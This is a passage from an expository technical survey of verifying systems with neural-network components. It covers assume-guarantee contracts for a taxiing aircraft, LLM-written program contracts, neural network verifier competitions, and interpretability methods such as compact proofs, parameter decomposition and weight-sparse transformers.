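For the car and the dosing device, somebody had to think of a suitable ψ. This is harder when the network interprets camera images, because nobody can write a formula for the images that show an aeroplane to the left of a line. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues instead compute the contract from the other parts. Their example is an experimental system that keeps an aeroplane near the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the plane's distance from the line and its heading from a camera image, and a controller steers using these estimates. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

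Let M<sub>1</sub> be the controller and the plane's motion, M<sub>2</sub> the camera and the network, and P the safety property. As in the car example, if M<sub>1</sub> satisfies P in all surroundings that satisfy an assumption A, and M<sub>2</sub> satisfies A, then M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub> together satisfy P. Many choices of A would work, but some would rule out networks with which the system would satisfy P. Păsăreanu and colleagues compute the weakest A, which M<sub>2</sub> satisfies exactly when the whole system satisfies P.

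Their algorithm starts by letting the network report anything, however wrong. It adds an error state that M<sub>1</sub> enters whenever P fails, then hides every event that the contract shouldn't mention, such as the steering commands. With those events hidden, the same sequence of reports may fit several situations, so the algorithm groups those situations and treats the group as an error if any one of them is. Finally, it allows all sequences that can never occur and deletes the error states. The result is a small machine that accepts only safe sequences of reports.

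In the simplest version, the taxiway has a left, a centre and a right zone, and the plane can point left, straight or right. If the plane is in the centre and pointing straight, every report is safe for the moment. If a wrong report then makes the controller turn right, the plane ends up in the right zone, pointing right, and will break one of the limits unless the next command is a left turn. Three of the nine possible reports lead to a left turn: centre zone and pointing right, right zone and pointing straight, and right zone and pointing right. The network can therefore report the wrong zone or the wrong heading without breaking the contract.

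Păsăreanu and colleagues turn such cases into requirements on single images, which developers can test using labelled examples. They prove that any network that meets all these requirements satisfies the weakest contract. The method also works with finer divisions. With 101 zones, M<sub>1</sub> had 92,709 states, and the algorithm took about 82 seconds to produce a 301-state contract stated only in terms of the network's reports.

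Păsăreanu and colleagues did not prove that TaxiNet satisfies its contract, and they consider such a proof infeasible because nobody can precisely model the camera and every kind of weather. Instead, they measured how often one version of the network made each kind of error on 11,108 images, and modelled errors in position and heading as independent. By those figures, when a plane is in the right-hand zone and pointing right, the network's report is fully correct only about 31% of the time, but it is one of the three safe reports about 74% of the time. The derived contract is therefore much easier to meet than a requirement that every report be correct, yet the network would still break it in about a quarter of these dangerous cases. For this reason, they suggest using the contract as a monitor that stops the plane when a report is unsafe. The probability of such a stop approaches 1 as the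 plane continues to taxi, though it rises much more slowly with a more accurate network.

### Whether learned parts can have contracts

Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, argue that learned parts have no specification in the usual sense, since people use machine learning precisely when they can't write one. They contrast this with a program that prepares tax returns, which has separate parts to calculate the income, calculate the deductions and write the report. Each part's output is either right or wrong for its inputs. If a return is wrong, a programmer can find the faulty part, and repairing it never makes a correct return wrong unless another part already had a fault.

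The other program writes captions for photographs. One network detects objects, a language model writes 500 sentences about them, and a third part picks the best. In an example that Kästner and colleagues take from earlier research, the program described a blender sitting on a cake. The detector had reported, with low confidence, a blender that wasn't there. The language model had treated a sitting blender as plausible, and the last part had chosen the sentence despite the low confidence. It is unclear which part to repair. In another case, the researchers corrected the detector's output by hand, and the caption got worse because it now included a person who wasn't in the picture. The corrected output was more accurate, but no contract specified which of its properties the language model relied on, so nobody could tell whether the change was a refinement.

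Kästner and colleagues concede that ordinary software rarely has complete specifications either. Most of it has informal documentation at best. But in their view, programmers could supply a specification if asked, whereas people often disagree about what the right caption is and expect a learned part to be wrong some of the time.

The car and the taxiing plane suggest a partial answer, which is to derive the contracts from the goal of the whole system and exclude only outputs that would endanger that goal. Nobody has specified good steering or described what a taxiway looks like. This approach can also work for a group of language-model agents if its goal is precise enough. For example, if no code may reach customers before it passes a set of tests, the part that releases code has a clear requirement, whatever the other agents write. Captioning has no precise goal from which to derive such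 requirements.

Deriving a contract also requires a usable model of everything outside the part. Kästner and colleagues describe a house in which separate programs control the heating, a ceiling fan and the windows. A contract about room temperature for any one of these programs would have to account for air currents, the layout of the house and what the other two are doing. The car proof avoids this problem because a few lines of arithmetic describe everything outside the part.

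### Contracts written by language models

Even where contracts are possible, writing them is slow. Experts needed months to verify a parser for X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. Language models can now do part of this work and are fairly good at it for single functions. In *Beyond Postconditions* (2025), between 67% and 81% of the contracts that models wrote were sound at the first attempt, and ten attempts raised this to at least 90%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model improved from about 68% to about 89% on DafnyBench, which asks models to restore missing proof hints. Models do worse on harder code. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), a verifier accepted 51% of the simplest functions but only about 12% of functions with loops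 or concurrency.

Language models find it harder to write contracts that fit together than to write a contract for a single function. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) introduces DafnyCOMP, a benchmark of 400 programs, each with two to five functions that pass results to each other. On the 300 programs whose functions form a simple chain, the best model succeeded 2% of the time with eight attempts, and most models stayed below 1%. The same models had passed more than 58% of earlier single-function tests.

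In the 2025 preprint, Xu and colleagues removed the contracts from verified programs and asked models to write them again. They attributed 39% of the 900 failures they examined to contracts that were adequate for one function but not for the next. In one program, a function added up the digits of a number, and the model left out the guarantee that the result is never negative. The function's own proof didn't need this guarantee, but the next function assumed it, so the verifier rejected the whole program.

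Xu and colleagues concluded that the models' architecture prevents this kind of reasoning, but the way they built the benchmark is evidence against that. They produced the verified programs with Claude 4 Sonnet, one of the models that did badly on the test. It worked on small pieces, revised them up to ten times after feedback from the verifier, and succeeded with 564 of 1,200 programs. The tasks differ because the model could also write the code when it built the programs, but the lack of feedback on the test probably explains part of the poor result.

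Lin and colleagues' tool, VERDICT, gives the models much more opportunity to correct mismatches. It assigns one agent to each function. The agent writes a contract, makes provisional assumptions about the functions called by its own, and runs a verifier. If a proof fails because another function's contract guarantees too little or assumes too much, the agent can ask that function's agent to change it. When a contract changes, the agents whose functions depend on it recheck their proofs.

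With Claude Opus 4.5, VERDICT processed the complete certificate parser, which has 20,423 lines and 210 functions, in under six hours on average. It proved every goal about runtime errors, such as invalid memory access or division by zero, and 90.6% of the goals about the contracts. An earlier tool with the same model proved 58.3% of the runtime-error goals and 59.6% of the contract goals. When VERDICT's agents could not make requests to each other, the share of contract goals proved fell from 99.7% to 81% on two smaller parts of the parser with long chains of calls.

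This result is weaker than a proof that the parser is correct, because a parser can misread every certificate without causing a runtime error. The absence of runtime errors is also an easier target than the functional contracts in DafnyCOMP, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable. A runtime-error proof that relies on an unproved contract is incomplete, and Lin and colleagues claim only a near-complete absence of runtime errors.

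An automatic verifier rejects a contract whose guarantees the code doesn't meet, but it can't tell whether the contract's assumptions are reasonable. An agent that fails to prove something can strengthen its function's assumption, which leaves the callers to prove that it holds, and their agents can do the same. The assumption may eventually reach a function that nothing else in the program calls. Lin and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the assumptions of these outermost functions are true, so a person still has to read them and decide whether real inputs will satisfy them.

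## Proving that a neural network meets its guarantee

A neural network verifier is a program that checks a whole range of inputs at once, such as the sensor readings that the crosswind car's contract covers. It calculates limits that the network's outputs can't exceed for any input in the range, then compares those limits with the requirement.

### Interval bounds and what they forget

Most networks that verifiers handle consist of layers of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so a negative sum becomes 0. If each input lies in a known interval, the verifier can calculate an interval for the output. Repeating this for every layer takes about twice as long as running the network once. The final interval is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every possible output and perhaps other values, so if the whole interval meets the requirement,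 every real output does too.

Intervals are often too wide because they don't record how neurons depend on each other. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons both output x, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. But the verifier uses only the interval [0, 1] for each neuron, so it has to allow for 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, and its bound is [−1, 1]. The coarse model of the robot in the corridor raised a false alarm for much the same reason.

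One remedy is to cut the input range into n equal pieces and bound each piece separately. Each neuron's value varies by at most 1/n within a piece, so the bound on their difference narrows to ±1/n, and 11 pieces are enough to prove that the result stays below 0.1. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into 11 pieces makes 161,051 boxes, and doing the same for a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values makes 11<sup>3,072</sup>. The other remedy is to store each neuron as a formula in x. Both formulas are then x, so their difference is x − x = 0 and the input range doesn't need to be cut.

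### Linear relaxation and branch-and-bound

Exact formulas soon become unmanageable, because every ReLU bends at zero and the bends multiply from layer to layer. Verifiers therefore enclose each ReLU between two straight lines, a method called linear relaxation. Suppose x now runs from −1 to 1 and both neurons output max(0, x). Over this range,

x/2 ≤ max(0, x) ≤ (x + 1)/2.

Subtracting the lower line of one neuron from the upper line of the other gives at most ½, so the difference lies in [−½, ½]. That is half the width of the interval bound, but the true difference is 0.

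The lower line could have had any slope from 0 to 1. A slope of ½ gives the best bound here, while a slope of 0 would have given one no better than [−1, 1]. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe how the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts such slopes by gradient ascent, changing them in small steps that improve the bound.

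Splitting the range at x = 0 removes the rest of the error. For negative x both neurons output 0, and for positive x both output x, so the difference is 0 in each half. Branch-and-bound automates this splitting. The verifier first bounds the whole range. If the bound is too loose, it picks an input, or a neuron whose sum could be positive or negative, and splits the problem into two cases. It drops every case whose bound meets the requirement and splits the others again. Most verifiers also search for a counterexample, usually by changing an input in steps that move the output toward a violation.

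The number of cases can double with each neuron split. The networks for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, have 300 ReLU neurons each, which allows up to 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, cases. The actual number is usually far smaller, because many neurons stay on one side of zero throughout the input range and never need splitting.

A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time or memory. An incomplete one is faster but may return "unknown". The competition included a deliberately minimal incomplete tool, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. This comparison is somewhat unfair to simple methods, because the designers of several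 problem sets had removed cases that linear relaxation could prove.

Results on ACAS Xu show why the leading tools combine relaxation with splitting. The leading tools proved 139 properties. SuperSimple proved 54 of these, and Agate, which uses plain intervals but splits the five inputs, proved 85. On a set of image classifiers with 784 or 3,072 inputs, Agate proved nothing, while SuperSimple proved 21 properties and the best tools 25. Agate was unfinished, so some of its failures may have other causes, but splitting that many inputs would not have worked anyway.

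A verifier can also bound several neurons jointly. In the example above, a joint bound could record that the two neurons are always equal. In *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, Ferrari, Mueller and colleagues (2022) use joint bounds inside branch-and-bound. They point out that joint bounds capture more of the dependencies between neurons but are incomplete on their own, whereas branch-and-bound with quick, loose bounds is complete but becomes less effective as networks grow.

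### What the complexity result means in practice

In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a requirement of this kind is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, since it only takes one run of the network. But nobody knows a polynomial-time method that finds a counterexample, or rules one out, for every network.

Verification is hard in general because a network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes max(0, 1 − a − b − c) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. Further neurons can detect any input strictly between 0 and 1. An input that passes all these checks exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast verifier for all networks could also solve all such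 puzzles quickly.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that the networks people want to verify are among the hard ones. The competition included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved all of them. The theorem also doesn't limit incomplete methods, which can always answer "unknown".

The number of parameters does not determine the difficulty either. PyRAT, which came third, proved 15 of 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but none of the 68 true properties of a 275-parameter network that models the stability of a drone's controller. Two other tools proved all 68. The tool Relusplitter can rewrite a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify, because the inputs to more of its neurons can be either positive or negative.

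Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this reduces its accuracy. Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers this way. One of them labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved for 66% of the images that the label was right and would stay right if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255. For the same design trained to tolerate changes of 8/255, the corresponding figures were 57% and 35%. A wider version of the first network labelled 85.4% correctly, but the proven share fell to 60%, and α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.3% of the images, up from 6.6%.

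### Splitting a network to save memory

Verifiers do most of their computation on graphics processors, and on deep networks they may run out of memory before they run out of time. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) tested α,β-CROWN and another leading verifier, NeuralSAT, on image classifiers of increasing depth, using a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Both could handle networks with up to 9 blocks of layers, but they ran out of memory on every property for networks with 12 or more.

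The CoVeNN tool cuts a network into consecutive pieces, usually two or three, and runs an existing verifier on one piece at a time. The guarantee about one piece's outputs becomes the assumption about the next piece's inputs. CoVeNN has to choose the boundaries because nobody designed them. It looks for places between layers where few values cross, prefers later cuts, and makes each piece as large as the verifier can handle.

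The contract at each cut is a list of intervals, one for each neuron. This saves memory but brings back the x − x problem, because the intervals don't record how the next piece's inputs depend on each other. The intervals have to be wide enough to contain every value the earlier piece can output and narrow enough for the proof about the later piece to succeed. CoVeNN searches for such intervals in rounds.

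Duong and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose first output must always be larger than its second. The verifier first proves that two neurons at the cut lie in [−5, 5] and [−10, 10], but these ranges are too wide to prove the goal. CoVeNN then searches for inputs that push the neurons to their extremes, and the values it finds reach only [−2, 2] and [−4, 4]. The true limits must lie between the proven ranges and these, so CoVeNN proposes [−3, 3] and [−5, 5].

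The verifier can't prove the proposed limits, but its failed attempt shows that the first neuron never goes more than 1 below −3, which proves a lower limit of −4. The other limits follow in the same way, giving the intervals [−4, 4] and [−7, 7]. These intervals hold for the first piece and are narrow enough to prove the goal for the second.

The main test had 140 properties of seven networks, with an hour allowed for each. On its own, NeuralSAT proved 14 and α,β-CROWN proved 11. CoVeNN, running NeuralSAT inside it, proved 45 using only its initial intervals and 95 after refining them. The deepest network had 110 layers and about a million neurons, and CoVeNN proved 13 of its 20 properties by splitting it into three parts. On the shallowest image classifier, which fitted into memory without being split, CoVeNN and NeuralSAT both proved 11 of 20. This suggests that much of the gain comes from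 saving memory.

CoVeNN can't show that a property is false, because it returns only "proved" or "unknown". Of the 140 properties in the study, 42 were not settled by any tool. CoVeNN's contracts are much narrower than the car's. They hold only for the input range of one proof, and they don't describe what either piece of the network does. An engineer who wants to replace half of the network would learn little from them.

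### What current verifiers can handle

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. Its main part had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. Each problem had an input range, a requirement on the outputs and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, by either proving that the requirement held or finding a counterexample. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and gave no answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

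These six problem sets show the range of sizes and properties:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | The controller is stable within a region | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The certificate is valid in every state | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is acceptable throughout a region | 186 of 186 |
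| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same near one image | 123 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | The label stays the same near one image | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays the same near one image | 18 of 18 |

In other problem sets, tools had to determine whether a network's prediction error stays within limits, whether a larger input always gives a larger output, and whether predicted settings for a power grid respect its physical limits. Attempts to solve some of the ACAS Xu problems originally took days or never finished, but three tools now solve all 186, taking less than two minutes on each problem.

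The overall rate of 94% makes the tools look more capable than they are, since nearly a third of the problems concern small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 problems on Kaulen's classifiers, where he deliberately included hard cases. No tool proved any property for a set of traffic-sign classifiers that restrict most weights to +1 or −1, although α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples.

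A verifier can also be wrong. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT, for example, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while no other tool solved more than 123. That set's designers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples and warn that it may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT lost points for ten answers on other sets, so a second tool should confirm its proofs before anyone relies on them. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate.

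### Near one input or over the whole domain

Most of the image problems concern local robustness. For an image x with a known label, the verifier has to prove that the network gives that label to every image whose pixel values are all within ε of those in x. For the vision transformers, ε is 1/255, so each of the 3,072 pixel values can go up or down by one brightness level. One proof covers 3<sup>3,072</sup> images, or about 10<sup>1,466</sup>. This is about one in 10<sup>5,932</sup> of all possible images of that size, and the proof does not guarantee the correct label for a new photograph.

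Engineers can't simply require local robustness around every image, because a classifier that uses more than one label has to switch labels somewhere, and near that boundary a tiny change alters the answer. A requirement that covers every input needs a different form, such as the tolerance in the car's contract. Engineers can usually write one only when the inputs are a few physical quantities.

The safety certificates are the clearest example in the competition. A network marks some states of a control system as safe, and the verifier has to prove that every marked state respects the safety limits and that the system can never leave the marked set once it is inside. Because the designers build the controller and the equations of motion into the same network, the proof covers any number of steps, unlike checks on single ACAS Xu advisories. α,β-CROWN proved six of the twelve certificates valid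 and found counterexamples to the other six.

For systems that use a camera, researchers sometimes put an image generator in front of the network. One set of problems concerns an aircraft that steers along a taxiway. The generator produces an image from the plane's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the scenery, and the controller acts on that image. The combined network has only four inputs, and nine tools solved all 60 problems in the set. The proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce, so their relevance to a real aircraft depends on how closely the generator imitates the real camera.

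### Why language models are out of reach

Verifiers need requirements written as numerical inequalities. For images, it is reasonable to require that a network tolerate a small change in every pixel. Text has no equally natural range of changes to tolerate, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it.

The competition's text problems, called safeNLP, show how researchers work around this. They use two classifiers, one that detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and one that deals with medical questions. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways, used a language model to turn every version into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contained all the versions. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes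 and found counterexamples in 662.

Neither result applies directly to real sentences. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. The proofs also cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the 30 numbers.

Full language models are also too large for current methods. The vision transformers in the competition use the same basic design as language models but have only two or three layers, and α,β-CROWN still failed on 77 of 200 problems. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies single predictions of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. For a shift of 0.002 in the numbers that represent the text, the largest reported, it certified the next token in 20 of 50 samples. Such a shift is generally much too small to turn one word into another. A smaller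 safety margin had certified 27 samples, but the researchers increased it after finding false certificates. They found none in 450 checks with the larger margin, which supports the method but doesn't prove it sound.

Today's models can be thousands of times larger than GPT-2, and each of an answer's many tokens becomes part of the input for the next. Even a much faster verifier would have no specification to check a general-purpose assistant against. SafeNLP suggests a more limited use, in which small verified classifiers screen the inputs to a larger model. The guarantee would cover the classifiers within the boxes that the verifier checked, but not what the larger model does with the inputs that pass.

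## Looking for modules inside a neural network, or training them in

CoVeNN splits a network where few values cross between the pieces, regardless of what the pieces do. A proof might be much shorter if it followed the parts that the network formed in training, because someone who knows what a part does can skip checking most of the cases. Gross and colleagues tried this on their 151 small transformers, which output the largest of four numbers.

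### Proofs that follow a network's own parts

Each of these transformers has a single attention layer, which scores every input number, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes the inputs in those proportions. Gross and colleagues split the calculation into three paths. A scoring path sets the shares, a copying path turns the mixture into ratings for the 64 possible answers, and a direct path carries the last input number straight to the output.

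The weights contain a simple algorithm. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, so the largest usually gets most of it. The copying path then gives the highest rating to whichever number got the most attention. The direct path has almost no effect.

The first short proof uses the three paths and a theorem about networks of this kind. The theorem reduces each sequence to simpler ones that keep the largest number and the last number, and use at most one other number. For example, 5, 9, 40, 12 reduces to sequences such as 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12. If the network answers 40 to all the simpler sequences, it also answers 40 to the original. The proof therefore deals with at most 64<sup>3</sup>, or 262,144, combinations of three numbers, in a few proportions each, instead of 16.8 million sequences.

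Still shorter proofs can't afford to go through all those combinations. They find the worst case for each path separately and add up the results. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies in all, including these:

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% |
| Bound the paths separately, adjusting for shared inputs | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% |
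| Bound the paths separately, without the adjustment | 2<sup>21</sup> | 34.9% |
| Simplify the direct path and bound the leftovers crudely | 2<sup>21</sup> | 0.0003% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the provable share changes. The drop from 70.2% to 34.9% has the same cause as the x − x problem with interval bounds. If two paths depend on the same number, calculating the worst case for each path separately allows that number to be 10 in one path and 50 in the other. The adjustment moves the shared number's average effect from one path to the other before calculating the worst cases, so most of that number's effect is calculated from a single value.

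### Why small leftovers ruin a proof

The last row of the table shows how weak a proof can be when it must allow for something nobody has explained. Gross and colleagues examine this problem for the scoring path, which multiplies four matrices (tables of weights). Each matrix consists of a simple pattern plus a remainder that looks like noise. In one network, the product of the four remainders changes the difference between any two numbers' scores by at most 1.85. The score rises by about 7 from one number to the next, so the noise is normally far too small to give a smaller number a higher score than a larger one.

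Finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying out the matrices, which is the work that a short proof tries to avoid. Cheaper methods give much looser limits:

| What the proof measures | Limit on the noise |
|---|---|
| Every entry of the multiplied remainders | 1.85 |
| The most that the multiplied remainders can stretch any input | 10.7 |
| The most that each remainder can stretch an input, multiplied together | 43 |
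| A quicker estimate of each remainder's stretch, multiplied together | 2,732 |

With a limit of 43, the proof has to allow for noise that outweighs a gap of six between two numbers. A limit of 2,732 is several times the difference in score between 0 and 63, so the proof can't even show that the network gives 63 a higher score than 0.

The limits grow because the proof leaves out the directions in which each matrix stretches its input. Suppose one matrix stretches north–south distances by a factor of 4 and reduces all others to zero, while the next does the same for east–west distances with a factor of 1.4. Applied in turn, they reduce every input to zero, but a proof based only on the two factors can only limit the stretch to 4 × 1.4 = 5.6.

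Gross and colleagues lowered the limit to 5.67 by tracking the matrices in more detail, without multiplying all four together. But they suspect that there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up in a network. If they are right, a proof that takes little computation may not exist even for a network that works well. They suggest using arguments about typical noise instead, which would give up certainty about the worst case.

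Errors also build up from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to generate compact proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a separately trained tool that describes a network's internal state at many layers with a single list of features. Let ε<sub>l</sub> be the limit on the description's error after layer l. Then

ε<sub>l</sub> = K<sub>l</sub> ε<sub>l−1</sub> + δ<sub>l</sub>,

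where K<sub>l</sub> is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and δ<sub>l</sub> is the new error that the description makes at that layer. If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.1, the limit is 0.1 after one layer and about 102 after ten. If every layer halves differences instead, the limit never reaches 0.2.

Part of the new error arises because several features act on the same neuron, and the neuron's output is then not the sum of their separate effects. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on such interactions reduces this error. In a language model with 33 million parameters, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full description's performance at one layer with the penalty, compared with 10% without it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* still reports useful bounds only for single layers of neurons,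 not for a whole model.

Compact proofs may be more useful for now as a test of explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two research groups gave incompatible but seemingly valid accounts of how the same model performs a task. Proofs offer a way to choose between them, because a proof based on the account that captures more of the real mechanism should certify higher accuracy for the same amount of computation. Gross and colleagues found that, in their own networks, proofs of equal length could certify higher accuracy when the scoring path was closer to the simple pattern they had assumed.

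### Whether ordinary networks have modules

The three paths of these transformers come from the architecture, which the designers knew in advance. Whether training also creates modules is a separate question. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated a network as a graph in which neurons are points and the size of each weight is the strength of a link. They used an algorithm to divide the neurons into clusters, calculated the share of each cluster's link strength that leads outside it, and added up the shares. If there are two clusters and each sends a tenth of its link strength outside, the total is 0.2.

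Trained networks usually scored lower than untrained ones, and often lower than networks with the same weights in shuffled positions. Training therefore tends to create clusters. But this measure corresponds to Simon's near-decomposability and has the same limitation when a weak connection between clusters can decide the outcome. It also doesn't measure what any cluster does.

Neurons may be the wrong units to cluster because of superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart. Activating one feature at strength 1 then also produces a value of −0.5 for each of the other two. If the features rarely occur together, the network can set the negative values to zero and lose little. But each neuron takes part in several features, so dividing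 the neurons into clusters splits features across clusters.

Superposition affects links as well. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as 331 million direct links between tokens, positions, internal features and outputs. The strongest direct link from the token "IN" to an output raises the predicted probability that "utions" comes next. In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so the link can only make predictions worse. It exists because many links share the same 256 internal dimensions, and other links normally outweigh it. Someone inferring the network's structure from its largest links would mistake this one for a useful connection.

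Turner and colleagues could remove the 70% of links with the least effect with almost no increase in prediction error. That still left about 100 million links, and nearly half the links in a random sample improved the predictions on average. When they kept only 1% of the links, about as many as the original network has parameters, performance was much worse. They think a different choice of features might reveal a sparser structure, but nobody has found one for this network.

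Neurons may be better units than this suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features from sparse autoencoders, the most common tool for undoing superposition. This makes it easier to trace how a model produced a particular answer, but it doesn't supply modules, because the few neurons that matter can differ from one input to the next.

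### Splitting the weights instead of the neurons

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts, which avoids choosing between neurons. The parts must add up to the original weights, so a weight of 7 might be 4 in one part, 5 in another and −2 in a third. Training adjusts the parts until each input needs only a few of them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach, but each part took up as much memory as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the parts much smaller, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

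The analysis produced about 10,000 active parts, of which the model needs an average of 205 at each position in a text. Many parts in the attention layers span several attention heads, the units into which designers divide these layers. The architecture's modules are therefore a poor guide to what this network learned.

The parts of a network that aren't needed for a given input must be removable in any combination. Suppose one part raises an output by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts at once would wrongly count both as unneeded. Removing only one shifts the output by 5 and reveals the mistake. Without the stricter test, one could even invent a separate part for every training example, which would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly but only as a lookup table.

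The stricter test also allows explanations to be combined. If one set of parts accounts for the model's behaviour on one input and another set accounts for its behaviour on a second, both sets together should account for both. A compositional argument needs this property, and so far the decomposition has it only partly. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for combinations of unneeded parts whose removal changes the model's predictions the most. They measured the change as a divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320.

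The result shows that anyone who leaves out the other 98% of the parts is relying on their effects to cancel. It doesn't show that the model itself is fragile, because such removals never happen when the model runs normally. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement, since a thorough search can exploit random noise in parts that hardly matter. Their argument is reasonable for an explanation of typical behaviour, but a proof would have to bound the noise.

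The decomposition also loses some ability even without a hostile search. When the model used only the parts that mattered for each input, it predicted text about as well as the original model did after 8% to 12% of its training.

### Training with most weights at zero

Developers can also try to make a network simple from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which left little room for connections that exist only because of superposition.

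To find the part of a model that performs a task, researchers froze as many neurons and channels as possible at their average values while keeping performance high. Across 20 simple tasks, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has only nine links. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the place where the string ends.

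Another circuit decides whether a nested list needs one closing bracket or two. It measures nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it does. Similarly capable models with ordinary weights make the same mistake. The researchers used a description of a few parts to correctly predict a failure of the whole model on inputs they had not tried.

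Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues could not get far beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. They suggest training sparse models to imitate a large model on one narrow but important kind of task, such as refusing harmful requests.

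Finding a small circuit for one task doesn't show what each of its weights does elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights across a model's whole range of text. They deleted a weight, noted where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". A rule passed if at least 75% of the weight's effect on new text occurred where the rule applied.

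In the OpenAI model, 15% of non-zero weights reliably had such a rule. The figure was 9.6% for a smaller sparse model trained on children's stories and 1.5% for an ordinary model with the same design and training text. Sparse training helps, but most non-zero weights still have no reliable rule. Even a successful rule only predicts when a weight matters and doesn't explain what the weight computes.

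### When a small circuit is the wrong one

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on sparse models and again mostly found smaller circuits. He then used the same search to look for a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to learn this, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she".

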